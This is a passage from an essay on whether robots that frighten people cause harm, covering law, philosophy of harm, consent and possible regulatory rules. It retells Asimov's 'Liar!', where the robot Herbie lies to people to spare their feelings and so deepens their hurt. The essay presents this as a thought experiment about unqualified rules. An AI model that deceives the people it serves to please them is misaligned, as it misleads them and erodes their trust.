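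The report's list of top risks for each use of humanoids has a similar gap. Its psychological risks are mostly about people trusting a robot too much or becoming dependent on it. It lists no psychological risk for outdoor delivery or public security, although robots in those roles are among the most likely to surprise a stranger.

On 4 June 2026, IEEE approved work on a newer project with the same focus, the *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction* (P7027). It deals with risks such as excessive attachment and children confusing a robot with a caregiver. It applies to robots that interact with people repeatedly in homes, schools and similar places, so it will probably do little for a pedestrian who meets a robot once. It excludes industrial robots, even those that people work beside every day.

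### Suing over a fright

Safety standards set out what manufacturers should do to prevent harm, and liability law determines who pays if harm occurs. In common-law countries such as England, a person can sue for assault even if nobody touched them. In a 1348 case, a man struck at an innkeeper's wife with a hatchet and missed, and the court still awarded damages.

An assault is an act that makes someone expect immediate, unlawful contact, whether or not they are afraid. The person responsible must generally have acted intentionally or, in English law, recklessly, so an operator who frightens somebody by accident doesn't commit one. An operator who drives a humanoid at a stranger to film their reaction could. A robot that is merely eerie, or that stands some distance away, doesn't make people expect immediate contact.

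Claims over accidental frights fall under negligence, and courts were once reluctant to accept them. In 1888, the Privy Council in London rejected a claim by Mary Coultas, an Australian woman who suffered severe nervous shock when a train nearly hit her buggy. A railway gatekeeper had let the buggy onto a level crossing. The judges thought the harm was too remote from the gatekeeper's mistake, and they worried that allowing the claim would lead to many imaginary ones.

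In *Dulieu v White* (1901), an English court held that a pregnant woman could claim for harm caused by shock, even though nothing had touched her, because she had reasonably feared for her own safety. A carelessly driven horse van had crashed into the pub where she was working behind the bar. The shock made her ill and she gave birth prematurely.

English law allows claims for fright without contact if the fright causes a physical injury or a recognised psychiatric illness, but not if it causes only ordinary fear or distress. In *Page v Smith* (1995), the House of Lords held that a person can claim for psychiatric illness if the defendant put them in foreseeable danger of physical injury, even if nobody could have foreseen the illness. This rule helps people frightened by dangerous robots. Someone who falls ill after meeting a light, slow robot with a disturbing face would have to show that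 a reasonably resilient person might have fallen ill too.

In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court decided in *Saadati v Moorhead* that a claimant can prove mental injury without a psychiatric diagnosis. The disturbance must still be serious and prolonged, and go beyond ordinary annoyance.

### The new EU rules on defective products

A negligence claim requires proof that someone was careless, but EU law also makes manufacturers liable for defective products without such proof. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. According to its preamble, which refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the damage must be of a kind that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. The previous directive, from 1985, mentioned only death and personal injury, and left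 national courts to decide whether that included psychological harm.

EU countries have to put the new liability rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply six weeks later, so a court would judge a robot sold in between under the new liability rules but the old safety requirements.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. If the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Someone with a psychiatric illness could therefore rely on section 1.3.7 of the Machinery Regulation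 and argue that the manufacturer had ignored its duty to prevent psychological stress.

### A startled passer-by

Suppose a humanoid comes up behind a woman on a street and she gets a fright when she turns round. Nobody meant to scare her, so there is no assault. What she can claim depends mainly on what happens next:

| What happens to her | English negligence law | New EU product liability rules |
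|---|---|---|
| Her heart races, but she recovers within an hour | No claim | No claim |
| She stumbles and breaks her wrist | A claim if the operator was careless and an injury was foreseeable | A claim if a defect in the robot caused the fall |
| She develops post-traumatic stress disorder | A claim if the operator was careless and an injury or psychiatric illness was foreseeable | A claim if a defect caused the disorder and she has medical evidence |

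The broken wrist is the easiest case because it is an ordinary injury, and it doesn't matter that the robot never touched her. A heart condition makes the case harder. English law makes careless people pay for the full injury even when the victim was unusually fragile, but only if their carelessness put her at foreseeable risk of some injury.

She also has to sue the right person. If the operator was steering the robot and brought it too close, the robot may have had no defect, and her claim is against him. If its software made it follow people closely and silently, the manufacturer may be liable. When an operator combines programmed movement with remote control, as in Macau, it could be difficult to tell which of them is liable.

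Macau's civil code, which is modelled on Portugal's, would govern a claim there instead of these rules. It allows compensation for non-material harm that is serious enough to deserve legal protection. The claimant doesn't need a psychiatric diagnosis, but a court might well find that a fright that passed the same evening wasn't serious enough.

### A worker stressed for months

More rules protect a worker who has spent months beside a fast robot arm. A 1989 EU framework directive requires employers to assess the risks to workers' health and to protect workers in every aspect of their work. Employers can't leave this to the arm's manufacturer, because how stressful the arm is also depends on where they put it, how fast they run it and what job they give the worker.

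Getting compensation is still hard. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that employers can usually assume their workers can cope with the normal pressures of the job, unless they know of a particular problem or vulnerability. A worker who has told a manager that a robot arm is keeping them awake therefore has a much better claim than one who has said nothing. If the employer uses a robot that monitors stress, the robot's records could also help show that the employer knew.

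The worker must also have an illness, since stress alone is not enough. Under the new EU liability rules, depression or an anxiety disorder could qualify as medically recognised damage. Burnout is less certain to qualify, because the World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

The hardest part of a worker's claim may be proving that the robot caused their symptoms. The employer or manufacturer can blame the pace of work, fear of losing the job or trouble at home, and existing studies can't rule these out. The worker's best evidence would probably come from their own workplace, for example if their symptoms eased when the employer slowed the robot arm down and returned when the arm sped up again.

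## Is fright without injury a harm?

English law gives no compensation for a fright that passes within an hour, but that doesn't settle whether the fright harmed anyone. Some philosophers think harm requires damage to something a person has a lasting stake in, while others think suffering is enough.

### Feinberg's definition of harm

Legal philosophers often start from Joel Feinberg's definition in *Harm to Others* (Feinberg, 1984), under which one person harms another by wrongfully setting back their interests. Feinberg was working out what conduct the state may make criminal, and he needed a definition of harm to apply John Stuart Mill's 1859 principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Both the wrong and the setback are necessary. A new café that takes customers from an old one sets back the owner's interests, but this isn't harm in Feinberg's sense because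 it wrongs nobody. Nor is it harm to trespass on a farmer's field without damaging it, since the farmer is wronged but no interest is set back.

According to Feinberg's earlier essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, a person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests are interests in things people need whatever else they want, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are interests in long-term goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Even a strong passing desire creates neither. Most football fans badly want their team to win, but they have no interest of this kind in the result unless they have bet on the match.

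This is why a brief fright is usually not a harm. A man whose heart pounds for five minutes after he meets a robot would much rather have stayed calm, but his health, income and plans are unchanged. Feinberg distinguishes disappointment at losing something from a "loss" that consists only of the disappointment. He thinks people are often disappointed or frustrated without being harmed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes a passage from *Harm to Others* that lists anxiety and certain kinds of fear among "unhappy but not necessarily harmful experiences".

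Feinberg counts emotional stability and freedom from groundless anxiety among the welfare interests, so fear that lasts for months, or keeps someone off a street they need to use, can set back an interest. He gives no exact point at which this happens.

The definition also has an odd consequence for robots, because Feinberg holds that only human beings can invade an interest. An earthquake can do enormous harm in the everyday sense, but not in the legal sense that concerns him. Whether a robot's victim has suffered harm in that legal sense therefore depends on whether some person, such as the operator or the manufacturer, acted wrongfully. If everyone took proper care, someone who had months of nightmares because of the robot would not have been harmed in that sense.

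The most serious objection is that this definition separates fright from harm, although the two give us similar moral reasons. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, finds it awkward to accept that pain gives us the kinds of moral reasons that harm does, yet deny that pain is a harm. She is writing about Judith Jarvis Thomson and Joseph Raz, but the complaint also fits Feinberg's treatment of fright. We have reason to avoid frightening people, to warn them, and to comfort them afterwards, much as we do with bruises.

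Feinberg can fairly reply that he wanted a concept of harm narrow enough to justify sending people to prison, and most frights shouldn't be grounds for that. Shiffrin asks only about morality, not law, so they are partly answering different questions. Feinberg also didn't think the state has to ignore every unpleasant experience that falls short of harm.

### When is a fright a nuisance?

*Offense to Others* (Feinberg, 1988) is about those experiences. It first appeared in 1985 as the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. "Offense" here has a broader meaning than in everyday speech and covers a range of mental states that everyone dislikes, including disgust, shame and anxiety.

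To show that such states can matter to the law, Feinberg imagines a bus ride with 31 scenes that are unbearable in different ways. In one, a passenger plays with a hand grenade and leers at the others. The grenade is a toy, so nobody is in danger, but the other passengers can't know that and have to sit there until their stop. He argues that such behaviour can restrict people's liberty much as a noisy or smelly neighbour does.

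Feinberg borrowed his test from the law on such neighbours. Brubaker, in *Offense to Others*, a 1986 review of the book, describes it as a balance between how serious the offence is and how reasonable the conduct is. This is how the test might apply to the robot in Macau:

| Question | Macau |
|---|---|
| **Seriousness of the offence** | |
| How strong, lasting and widespread is the reaction? | Strong enough for a hospital visit, but apparently short; tourists had mostly liked the robot |
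| How easily can people avoid it? | Not easily, if it is behind them on a narrow pavement |
| Did they choose to be exposed to it? | No |
| **Reasonableness of the conduct** | |
| How important is it to the person doing it? | Moderately; he was testing a robot for promotion |
| How valuable is it to society? | Not very |
| Does it suit the place? | Doubtful on a narrow pavement at night |
| Could they do it elsewhere or differently? | Yes, indoors or at an announced show |
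| Is the motive spite? | Nobody has reported any |

On these answers, the state could restrict robot tests of this kind even if the woman suffered no harm. The case for a restriction would be weaker if the robot only waited behind her, as the tutoring centre's head claimed, and weaker still if it had been delivering medicine. Any penalty should be light. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Feinberg had in mind something like a parking ticket, used only where it would work and nothing milder would.

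*Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (Feinberg), a chapter in an earlier book, sets a stricter test, requiring that the conduct be likely to offend almost everybody. A humanoid that most tourists enjoy would clearly not meet that test, however badly it frightened a few people. In the later test, the number of people who would react badly is only one consideration among several.

Under the later test, it doesn't matter whether people's reactions are reasonable. Brubaker thinks many readers will find this hard to accept. Ignoring reasonableness is probably an advantage for frights, because someone who turns round and finds a machine behind them has no time to think before reacting. But it also means that fear of a perfectly safe robot counts as much as fear of a dangerous one if it is equally strong and common.

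Simpson argues in *Regulating offense, nurturing offense* that even if offence does restrict people's liberty, protecting them from it may encourage them to take offence more readily. A ban on frightening robots might similarly teach people that robots are frightening and keep them from getting used to robots. This worry is fair for unease, but less so for startle, which is a reflex. Feinberg could reply that his test still gives people plenty of chances to get used to robots, because it allows shows and demonstrations that they attend by choice.

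### Worse off than otherwise

A simpler idea, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen, meaning the world without the event that otherwise differs least from ours. If the robot hadn't been there, the pedestrian would have finished with her phone and walked home calmly, so the fright harmed her. On this account, the fright is a harm even if nobody acted wrongly and she has no lasting stake in staying calm.

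Whether the robot harmed her can depend on whether we mean harm overall or harm in some respect. Suppose the doctors who examine her after the fright discover an unrelated heart condition and treat it in time. She is then better off than if she had never met the robot, so the encounter didn't harm her overall. That sounds wrong to many people, and *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists five objections to the account, one of which is that it has difficulty explaining how someone can harm a person while benefiting them. But *What it means for an event to harm* also sets out a version of the account for harm in some respect. In that version, the robot harmed her because she would have been calmer that evening without the encounter, even though she would have been worse off in another way.

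Cases of preemption are harder. Suppose a cyclist was about to ring his bell right behind the same woman, and would have frightened her just as badly a second later. The robot frightens her first, and the cyclist sees this and brakes instead of ringing. Without the robot she would have been no better off, so on this account it did her no harm, even though it gave her a nasty fright.

The account has a related problem with omissions. If the operator of a robot that gives out sweets decides to stay at home, the children who would have met it are worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the account seems to imply that he harmed them.

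Defenders of the account have tried several repairs. Hanna argues that it can survive both problems, while a critical response, also titled *Harm*, argues that his defence fails. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes comparing what someone did only with the alternatives that bear on the question at hand. In the street, the question might be how the operator should have steered the robot. The relevant alternative would then be keeping it further away, and we would leave the cyclist out of the comparison. This seems promising, but the verdict then depends on which question we ask, and people may disagree about that.

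The account only describes how to compare, so it also needs a view of what makes someone better or worse off. Many philosophers count this as a strength, since people with different views of well-being can all use the account. The response to Hanna calls this neutrality illusory. The choice of view matters for a brief fright, because if well-being depends only on health and achievements, a woman who recovers in five minutes is no worse off.

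### Suffering as bad in itself

Hedonists hold that how well a person's life goes depends on how pleasant or unpleasant their experiences are. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that someone in severe pain has evidence from the experience itself that the pain is bad in some way. He extends this to all unpleasant experiences, partly by analogy. On this view, fear is bad for someone because of how it feels, even if it has no further consequences.

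On this view, the length of a fright matters as well as its strength. Suppose we could score the unpleasantness of each minute from 0 to 10. A pedestrian who scores 8 for five minutes totals 40. A worker who scores only 1 for an eight-hour shift totals 480, and does so again the next day. If we can add up suffering like this, mild anxiety beside a robot arm is a much bigger problem than an occasional scare in the street, although only the scare is likely to reach the news.

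The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that pain doesn't make a life as a whole go worse. As Shiffrin reports his view, pain frustrates a person's experiential interests (in how things feel) but not their critical interests (in what makes a life good). Someone looking back on a good life wouldn't consider it worse because a robot once startled them.

A hedonist can reply that some things, such as a stubbed toe, are bad for a person without spoiling their whole life. Dworkin's argument is also weaker in the worker's case. If years of anxiety don't make a life worse, it is hard to see the point of relieving anxiety.

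Even if every unpleasant moment is bad for someone, it doesn't follow that they have a complaint against whoever caused it. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives the example of a driver who briefly alarms someone by cutting in too sharply. The paper treats this as one of the trivial ways people hurt each other every day, and points out that justice is concerned with only some of them. A hedonist can accept this and still hold that the alarm was bad.

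### Conditions that oppose a person's will

Shiffrin rejects the idea that people are harmed when they are worse off than they were before or would otherwise have been. She starts from the thought that harms seem to matter more than benefits of a similar size. A surgeon may injure an unconscious patient to save them from something worse, but not only to give them a benefit such as a better memory. This difference would be hard to explain if harm and benefit were movements down and up the same scale.

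She thinks a condition is harmful mainly because it puts a person's will in significant conflict with their experience, life or circumstances. Pain is a clear example, because it forces something alien into the person's awareness. A disability, a disease or a severe loss can harm people similarly, by leaving them in a life that feels foreign to them. An unfulfilled preference is usually not enough to count as a harm.

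Like pain, a fright can take over someone's attention and body while it lasts, whether they like it or not. Shiffrin also criticises accounts of harm that look only at people's ability to run their own lives, because they tend to leave out temporary conditions that are unpleasant and intrusive. This suggests that even a brief fright could count as a harm. She doesn't discuss robots, though, and a very mild startle might not be a significant enough conflict to count as one.

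Her account also explains why the purpose of a fright matters. A robot that shouts to stop someone from stepping in front of a bus is easy to justify, because it does them a small harm to prevent a much greater one. If it jumps out at them to hand over a gift, the gift doesn't justify the fright, even if they are glad to have it, because it gives them a benefit rather than preventing a greater harm.

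Critics such as Frances Kamm and Glenn Cohen object that the account counts too many things as harms. It includes ordinary aches and common diseases, so presumably it would also include frights from barking dogs and alarm clocks. Shiffrin accepts that aches and diseases are harms. She argues that the reasons for relieving a condition don't get weaker because it is natural or happens to everyone. She also holds that a harm gives people reasons to prevent or relieve it, but that these aren't always strong enough to give the victim a claim against someone. On this view, a dog's bark can harm the person it frightens without giving them a claim against the owner.

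Thomson makes a distinction that is important for fear, between distress that depends on what someone believes, such as grief, anger and disappointment, and distress that doesn't, such as nausea and pain. According to Shiffrin, she argues that the first kind doesn't by itself give anyone a claim against the person who caused it. Someone may have a claim against being threatened, but because of what is wrong with threatening people, not because of the distress.

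A startle comes before a person can believe anything about the robot, so it is more like nausea, whereas fear that the robot will attack depends on a belief. Under this distinction, a flinch that lasts a second might give someone a claim when an hour of terror doesn't. This seems the wrong way round, which is a good reason to doubt that the distinction can decide such cases alone.

### Four cases

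The accounts are easier to compare when they have to deal with the same people:

- A pedestrian turns round and finds a humanoid close behind her. Her heart pounds for five minutes and then she is fine.
- A worker is anxious beside a fast robot arm on every shift for a year. He sleeps badly and dreads going in, but has no diagnosed illness.
- A visitor pays to walk through a horror show where robots jump out at people. She screams and laughs all the way round.
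- A hospital patient is afraid for several minutes that a humanoid in the lobby will grab him. It is light, padded and too weak to hurt anyone.

| | Feinberg: a harm? | Feinberg: a nuisance the state may restrict? | Comparative: worse off in some respect? | Hedonist: bad for the person? | Shiffrin: a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | No | Possibly | Yes, unless something else would have frightened her as much | Yes, slightly | Probably, a slight one |
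| Worker | Yes, if someone wronged him | Possibly, but the harm is the stronger ground | Depends on the alternative | Yes, seriously | Yes |
| Visitor | No | No | No, if she enjoys it | No, if she enjoys it | No, unless it overwhelms her |
| Patient | No, if it soon passes | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The disagreement about the pedestrian is smaller than it looks. Feinberg sets a higher threshold for "harm", but his offense principle still lets the state respond to her fright.

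On the comparative account, whether the arm harms the worker depends on what we compare his situation with. Suppose his well-being is 60 out of 100 with the fast arm, and would be 66 if the arm ran more slowly and 40 if he had no job. Running the arm fast makes him 6 points worse off than running it slowly. But if the factory would have closed without the arm, installing it made him 20 points better off. An employer who says "you'd have no job without this robot" may be right about the installation, but that doesn't answer a complaint about the speed.

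Whether the worker was harmed in Feinberg's sense depends on whether anyone wronged him. It is reasonable to think the employer did if it could easily have slowed the arm and didn't bother. If the employer had tried everything that could be expected, the worker might have suffered a serious setback but no harm in this sense.

If the worker stopped feeling anxious but his body remained under stress, a hedonist would have no objection until the worker felt ill. Feinberg could still object on the basis of the worker's interest in health. It is unclear whether people who work beside robots respond this way.

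The visitor's heart may beat as fast as the pedestrian's, which is a problem for anyone who defines harm by bodily signs of fear. A hedonist has to ask whether she finds the experience unpleasant, but people who enjoy horror may find the same moment both awful and delightful. Shiffrin gives a more natural explanation in a note on drugs and sex, where she writes that people sometimes seek an overwhelming experience and find the loss of control liberating, but that past some point it can become alienating, even frightening. On this view, the horror show would start to harm the visitor when she wants to get out and can't.

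On the comparative and hedonist accounts, it makes no difference that the patient's robot can't injure him. Whether he was harmed depends on what happened to him, and his fear was just as unpleasant even though it was mistaken. For Thomson, it matters a great deal that his fear depends on a belief. One reason to agree with her is that otherwise anyone could gain a claim against a harmless robot's owner by believing something silly about it. But people can't be expected to know the strength of a machine they have never seen before, so his belief may be a sensible mistake.

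The toy grenade suggests a better way to treat the patient's case. The passenger with the toy does wrong by frightening people on purpose, and the lack of real danger is no excuse. If the hospital had chosen a menacing-looking robot as a joke, it would have wronged the patient in much the same way. If it had taken reasonable care over the robot's appearance, he would still have had a bad experience, but it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged him.

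His fear also calls for a different remedy from the worker's. Shiffrin counts grief as a harm but doesn't think this gives us a standing reason to hide a death from people. How we relieve distress has to respect the values behind it. Similarly, the right way to relieve a mistaken fear is usually to explain what the robot can and can't do. If the robot really is dangerous, giving it a friendly face would relieve people's distress by misleading them.

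### Does consent remove the harm or only the wrong?

The horror show raises the question of what people accept when they agree to be near a frightening robot. In 1929, an American court considered a similar case about the Flopper, a Coney Island ride that threw people to the floor for fun. A young man broke his kneecap on it and sued. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against him, citing a Latin maxim usually translated as "he who consents cannot receive an injury".

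Sugarman, a legal scholar, calls that "transparently false". Consent may mean that the owner of the ride did nothing wrong, but it doesn't make the injury to the kneecap any less serious. The same is true of a horror-show visitor whose fright sets off a heart problem.

On the comparative and hedonist accounts, consent does not in itself make a fright less harmful, because agreeing to it does not leave the person any better off. Consent can matter indirectly, since people who expect a shock may enjoy it. On Feinberg's account, a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Valid consent removes the wrong, so the fright is not a harm even though the setback remains.

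For Shiffrin, whether fear is a harm depends on what the person consented to and why. The visitor wants to be frightened, so the fear doesn't conflict with her will and may not be a harm. The worker may have signed a contract that mentions the robot arm, but he never wanted the anxiety and put up with it for his wages. His signature might weaken his complaint against the employer, but the anxiety still conflicts with his will.

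One way to tell these two people apart is to ask whether each would accept the same experience without the fear. The worker would accept at once, but the visitor would want her money back.

Someone who buys a robot for their home is somewhere in between. They can usually switch the robot off, and they have accepted the ordinary movements they could see in a demonstration or read about in the manual, but not a sudden alarm at three in the morning that nobody mentioned. Their agreement also doesn't cover anyone else in the house, such as a child or a visiting grandmother.

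An employee's consent is harder to assess. *Assumption of Risk, After All* (2014) cites the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who held that people's responsibility for a risk they take depends on the conditions in which they choose, not just on the fact that they chose. For a job beside a robot arm, the important conditions would include whether the worker knew what the arm was like, could move to another post without losing pay, and could have the arm slowed down. Someone with savings and three other job offers has accepted much more by staying than someone who can't pay the rent without this job.

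A worker who freely takes a job, knowing what it involves, might reasonably accept the unease that remains after the employer has done what it can to reduce it. That doesn't mean they also accept a robot arm swinging past their face when an afternoon of reprogramming would have prevented it.

Of the people a robot might frighten, bystanders have accepted the least. People who go out arguably accept the ordinary surprises of a street, such as a bicycle bell or a dog behind a gate, but it is much more doubtful that in 2026 these include a humanoid standing behind them at night. An operator also can't treat their silence as agreement. Shiffrin suggests that people who want to expose themselves to harm have a greater burden to make that known, which implies that others should assume by default that people don't want it.

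That could change if humanoids became as common as bicycles, because people would then expect to meet them. An operator might argue that anyone who goes out accepts the occasional fright, but expecting a fright isn't the same as agreeing to it. If the only way to avoid robots is to stay at home, then by Scanlon's reasoning going out shows very little about what a person has accepted.

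## Should a robot be required to avoid frightening people?

People who never agreed to be near a robot have some claim not to be frightened by it. Regulators would have to turn that claim into a rule that designers and operators can follow, and there are four main candidates:

- a comfort rule, under which safety means preventing injury and illness, and fear is only a matter of comfort
- a weighing rule, under which fear is a cost, and a robot may cause it if the benefit is large enough
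- a limit rule, which caps severe startle and lasting stress but allows mild unease
- a ban on causing any fear at all

### Who holds each rule

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) comes close to the comfort rule. The first of its eight principles for robots that move among people is safety, and the second is comfort, which includes not causing annoyance or stress. A robot that stresses people therefore fails on comfort but can still pass on safety.

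In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (October 2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues draw a similar line. They define harm as physical injury or damage to health, and safety as keeping physical risk within bounds. They treat startle as a matter of whether people can anticipate the robot, and comfort as a matter of whether people understand what it can do. But they consider both of these qualities, along with safety, necessary for a trustworthy robot, and write that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary trials. They therefore define safety as the comfort rule does, but don't treat avoiding fear as optional. The safety limits they work out are all mechanical, such as limits on force and pressure.

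The drone planner by Yoon and colleagues follows the weighing rule, since it trades off a person's arousal against flight time. Feinberg's test for nuisances also follows this rule.

The *Expectable Motion Unit* is an example of the limit rule. Its designers set the robot arm's speed so that no more than 15% of approaches should make people move involuntarily. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) grade surprise, fear and shock by severity and derive duties from them. For example, a self-driving car must warn its passengers in time to limit their surprise.

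A regulator who copied some definitions of psychological safety word for word would forbid robots from causing even mild unease. In their 2017 survey, Lasota and colleagues count adverse psychological effects as harm and define psychological safety in a way that rules out any discomfort or stress. Zhong and Schmiedel likewise treat stress and discomfort as psychological harm. The guidelines against frightening the public that Chao and Kou proposed in Macau are closer to an actual ban.

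It is unclear which rule the public would choose. For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach people in well-being. They worried more about psychological and emotional safety than about injuries, but mostly that people would become attached to the robot or trust it too much. The robots were also at most 90 centimetres tall. People might have different worries about a large humanoid on a dark street.

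### Three hard cases

The rules give different answers when a robot has to shout a warning, when it moves through a crowd, and when someone fears it because of a mistake:

| Case | Comfort rule | Weighing rule | Limit rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loud warning prevents a collision | Allowed | Allowed if it prevents more harm than it does | Allowed if the rule exempts emergencies | Forbidden |
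| Someone in a crowd is always uneasy | Allowed | Depends on how useful the robot is | Allowed if few people are badly startled | Forbidden |
| Someone is afraid because of a false belief | Nothing required | The fear counts as a cost | Nothing required unless the fear is severe or lasting | The robot must leave or the fear must end |

Suppose a woman looking at her phone is about to step in front of a delivery robot that can't stop in time. A shout would startle her but save her from a broken leg. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, describes a similar case from a science fiction story by Isaac Asimov, in which a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. Clarke concludes that a useful robot has to judge how far it can breach its rules while keeping the risk tolerable.

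A ban on frightening people should have exceptions, because otherwise it would forbid a shout that prevents a collision. An exception for emergencies would help, but it needs limits. In an example from Sirgabsou and colleagues, a self-driving car turns into a street at dawn as a pedestrian and a dog step out from between parked cars. They stop short, and the car could slow down and steer round them, but it brakes so hard that it surprises both its passenger and the dog walker. A fair exception would cover a frightening action only when a gentler one wouldn't have worked, judging by what the robot could detect at the time. It should also take account of false alarms. If a robot shouts at 500 people for every collision it prevents, its maker should probably improve its brakes instead of relying on the shout.

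If each passerby has a 2% chance of feeling uneasy about a robot, and the robot passes 200 people, the chance that at least one of them feels uneasy is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A ban on causing any unease would therefore keep the robot off almost any busy street. A limit on severe startle wouldn't, but the limit has to suit the place. The 15% limit in the *Expectable Motion Unit* is for one person working at a table. On a pavement with 5,000 passersby a day, the same limit would allow a robot to startle 750 of them.

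The weighing rule has a different problem when many people benefit, because their small gains can add up to outweigh a serious harm to one person. If thousands of customers each get their parcels slightly sooner, the total benefit could seem to justify terrifying one frail pedestrian. A fixed limit on severe startle prevents that. Weighing makes more sense for mild unease, which people also put up with from buses and bicycles. The most reasonable approach is probably to set fixed limits on severe startle and lasting stress, and to weigh anything milder against the benefits.

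Fear based on a false belief calls for a different response. The hospital patient described earlier fears that a light, padded humanoid will grab him. To comply with a ban on frightening people, the hospital would have to remove the robot or calm him down, but it could calm him without telling him the truth. Pagliarani and colleagues use the example of a humanoid that hands cups of water to elderly patients, and suggest offering optional demonstrations to those who overestimate the risk. The demonstrations should be optional because making a frightened patient watch the robot could make him more afraid.

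Demonstrations won't stop people from flinching, though, and most passersby won't see one. A limit on how much a robot may startle people should therefore count everyone's reactions, even if they are wrong about the robot.

### What "Liar!" shows about an unqualified rule

Asimov's story "Liar!", first published in 1941 and reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is a thought experiment about an unlimited rule against harm. Under the First Law, his robots may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, allow a person to come to harm. A factory accidentally produces Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Herbie frightens a technician without touching him, by replying to thoughts he hasn't spoken.

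Herbie can detect hurt feelings, so it treats them as injuries and gives people the answers they want to hear. It falsely tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and chosen him as successor. Calvin soon learns from the colleague himself that he is marrying someone else, and the lie makes the news hurt her far more.

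She then confronts Herbie with a dilemma. Bogert and the director want to know what went wrong when the factory built the robot. Explaining would hurt their pride, because a machine would have solved a problem they couldn't, but staying silent would hurt them by withholding an answer they want. Unable to avoid hurting them, Herbie breaks down.

The rule fails in two ways. Herbie lies because it considers only how people will feel at that moment, not how they will feel when they find out. It breaks down because the rule forbids every hurt, however small. If the rule had a threshold, Herbie could have answered the question despite wounding someone's pride. Real robots can't read minds, but a manufacturer that puts a sweet face on a heavy, unreliable robot misleads its customers roughly as Herbie misled Calvin.

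The duty to prevent harm from other sources causes trouble too. In "Little Lost Robot", another story in the book, robots keep dragging workers out of radiation too weak to harm them in a short time, so the work can't continue. A rule about fear should therefore cover only fear that the robot causes. Otherwise, a hospital robot would have to calm every patient who is afraid of surgery.

### Objections and replies

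Engineers who object that fear is too subjective to certify are partly right, but inspectors could test for visible reactions instead. In the main *Expectable Motion Unit* experiment, two people independently checked video for signs such as rapid blinks, twitches and freezing. Their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It fell to 0.65 in the validation experiment, perhaps because the reactions were weaker. Pain is also subjective, and industrial robots already have limits based on it.

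This reply works less well for lasting stress, which often can't be seen on video and may come from the job itself. Researchers also haven't settled how serious such stress is. Sirgabsou and colleagues give stress their lowest severity grade, the same as surprise, and don't consider how long it lasts. That grade seems too low for stress that continues for months.

A ban on frightening people would also let the most fearful person rule out any robot. Limiting the share of people who react would prevent this, but the same few people might then be frightened every day. Pagliarani and colleagues propose separate physical safety limits for different groups, with cautious limits when the robot can't tell which group someone belongs to. If cities applied this to fear, every robot would again have to suit the most fearful person, because a robot can't tell which passersby are especially nervous.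 A limit for the general public and adjustments for individual workers would be a fairer compromise, since an employer can slow a robot arm down or move someone to another post.

Another worry is that robots required to avoid frightening people would freeze. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may halt or back away so often that nobody can work with them. A robot allowed to cause mild unease has less reason to do this, and inspectors could count unnecessary stops as failures. Slowing down doesn't always prevent fright. The *Expectable Motion Unit* was least successful at its closest approach, about 4 centimetres from people's fingertips. Although it slowed the arm to 3 centimetres per second there, people showed startle or surprise in 25% or 50% of approaches, depending on who judged the video. Stopping the arm further away would probably be better.

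If regulators tested only for fear, manufacturers might also disguise a dangerous robot instead of making it safer, because that could be the cheapest way to pass. People would then lose a reason to be careful. Pagliarani and colleagues report that people already trust home robots because of their expressive faces and plush surfaces, before seeing what the robots can do. Regulators should therefore first require a robot to pass physical safety tests, then check whether people judge its dangers correctly. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest comparing people's estimates of a robot's limits with its measured limits, and reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. A plush robot could then fail because people thought it was gentler than it is.

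The main objection to the comfort rule is that it leaves the burden on people who never agreed to the robot. A company that makes home robots will lose sales if its robots frighten customers, but passersby aren't customers. A defender of the rule could reply that the law can protect comfort too, as when cities restrict noise without having to show that it injures anyone. That is a good reply, but noise rules work best when they specify how loud a sound may be and at what hours. A comfort rule would need similar limits to protect passersby equally well, which would make it nearly the same as the limit rule.

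### What a testable requirement would contain

The EU's duty to prevent psychological stress sets no threshold. A testable requirement would have to specify whom it protects, what counts as a reaction, how many reactions are acceptable, how long people are exposed and how it treats bystanders. The table compares the *Expectable Motion Unit* experiment with an invented requirement for delivery robots:

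| Part | *Expectable Motion Unit* | Invented rule for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 29 people with an average age of 34 | Adults of all ages, including people who use walking aids |
| Measure | Signs of startle or surprise on video | Flinches, stumbles and sudden stops on video |
| Threshold | 15% of approaches | 1% of people |
| Exposure time | Repeated approaches, leaving out the first | The first encounter, with later ones reported separately |
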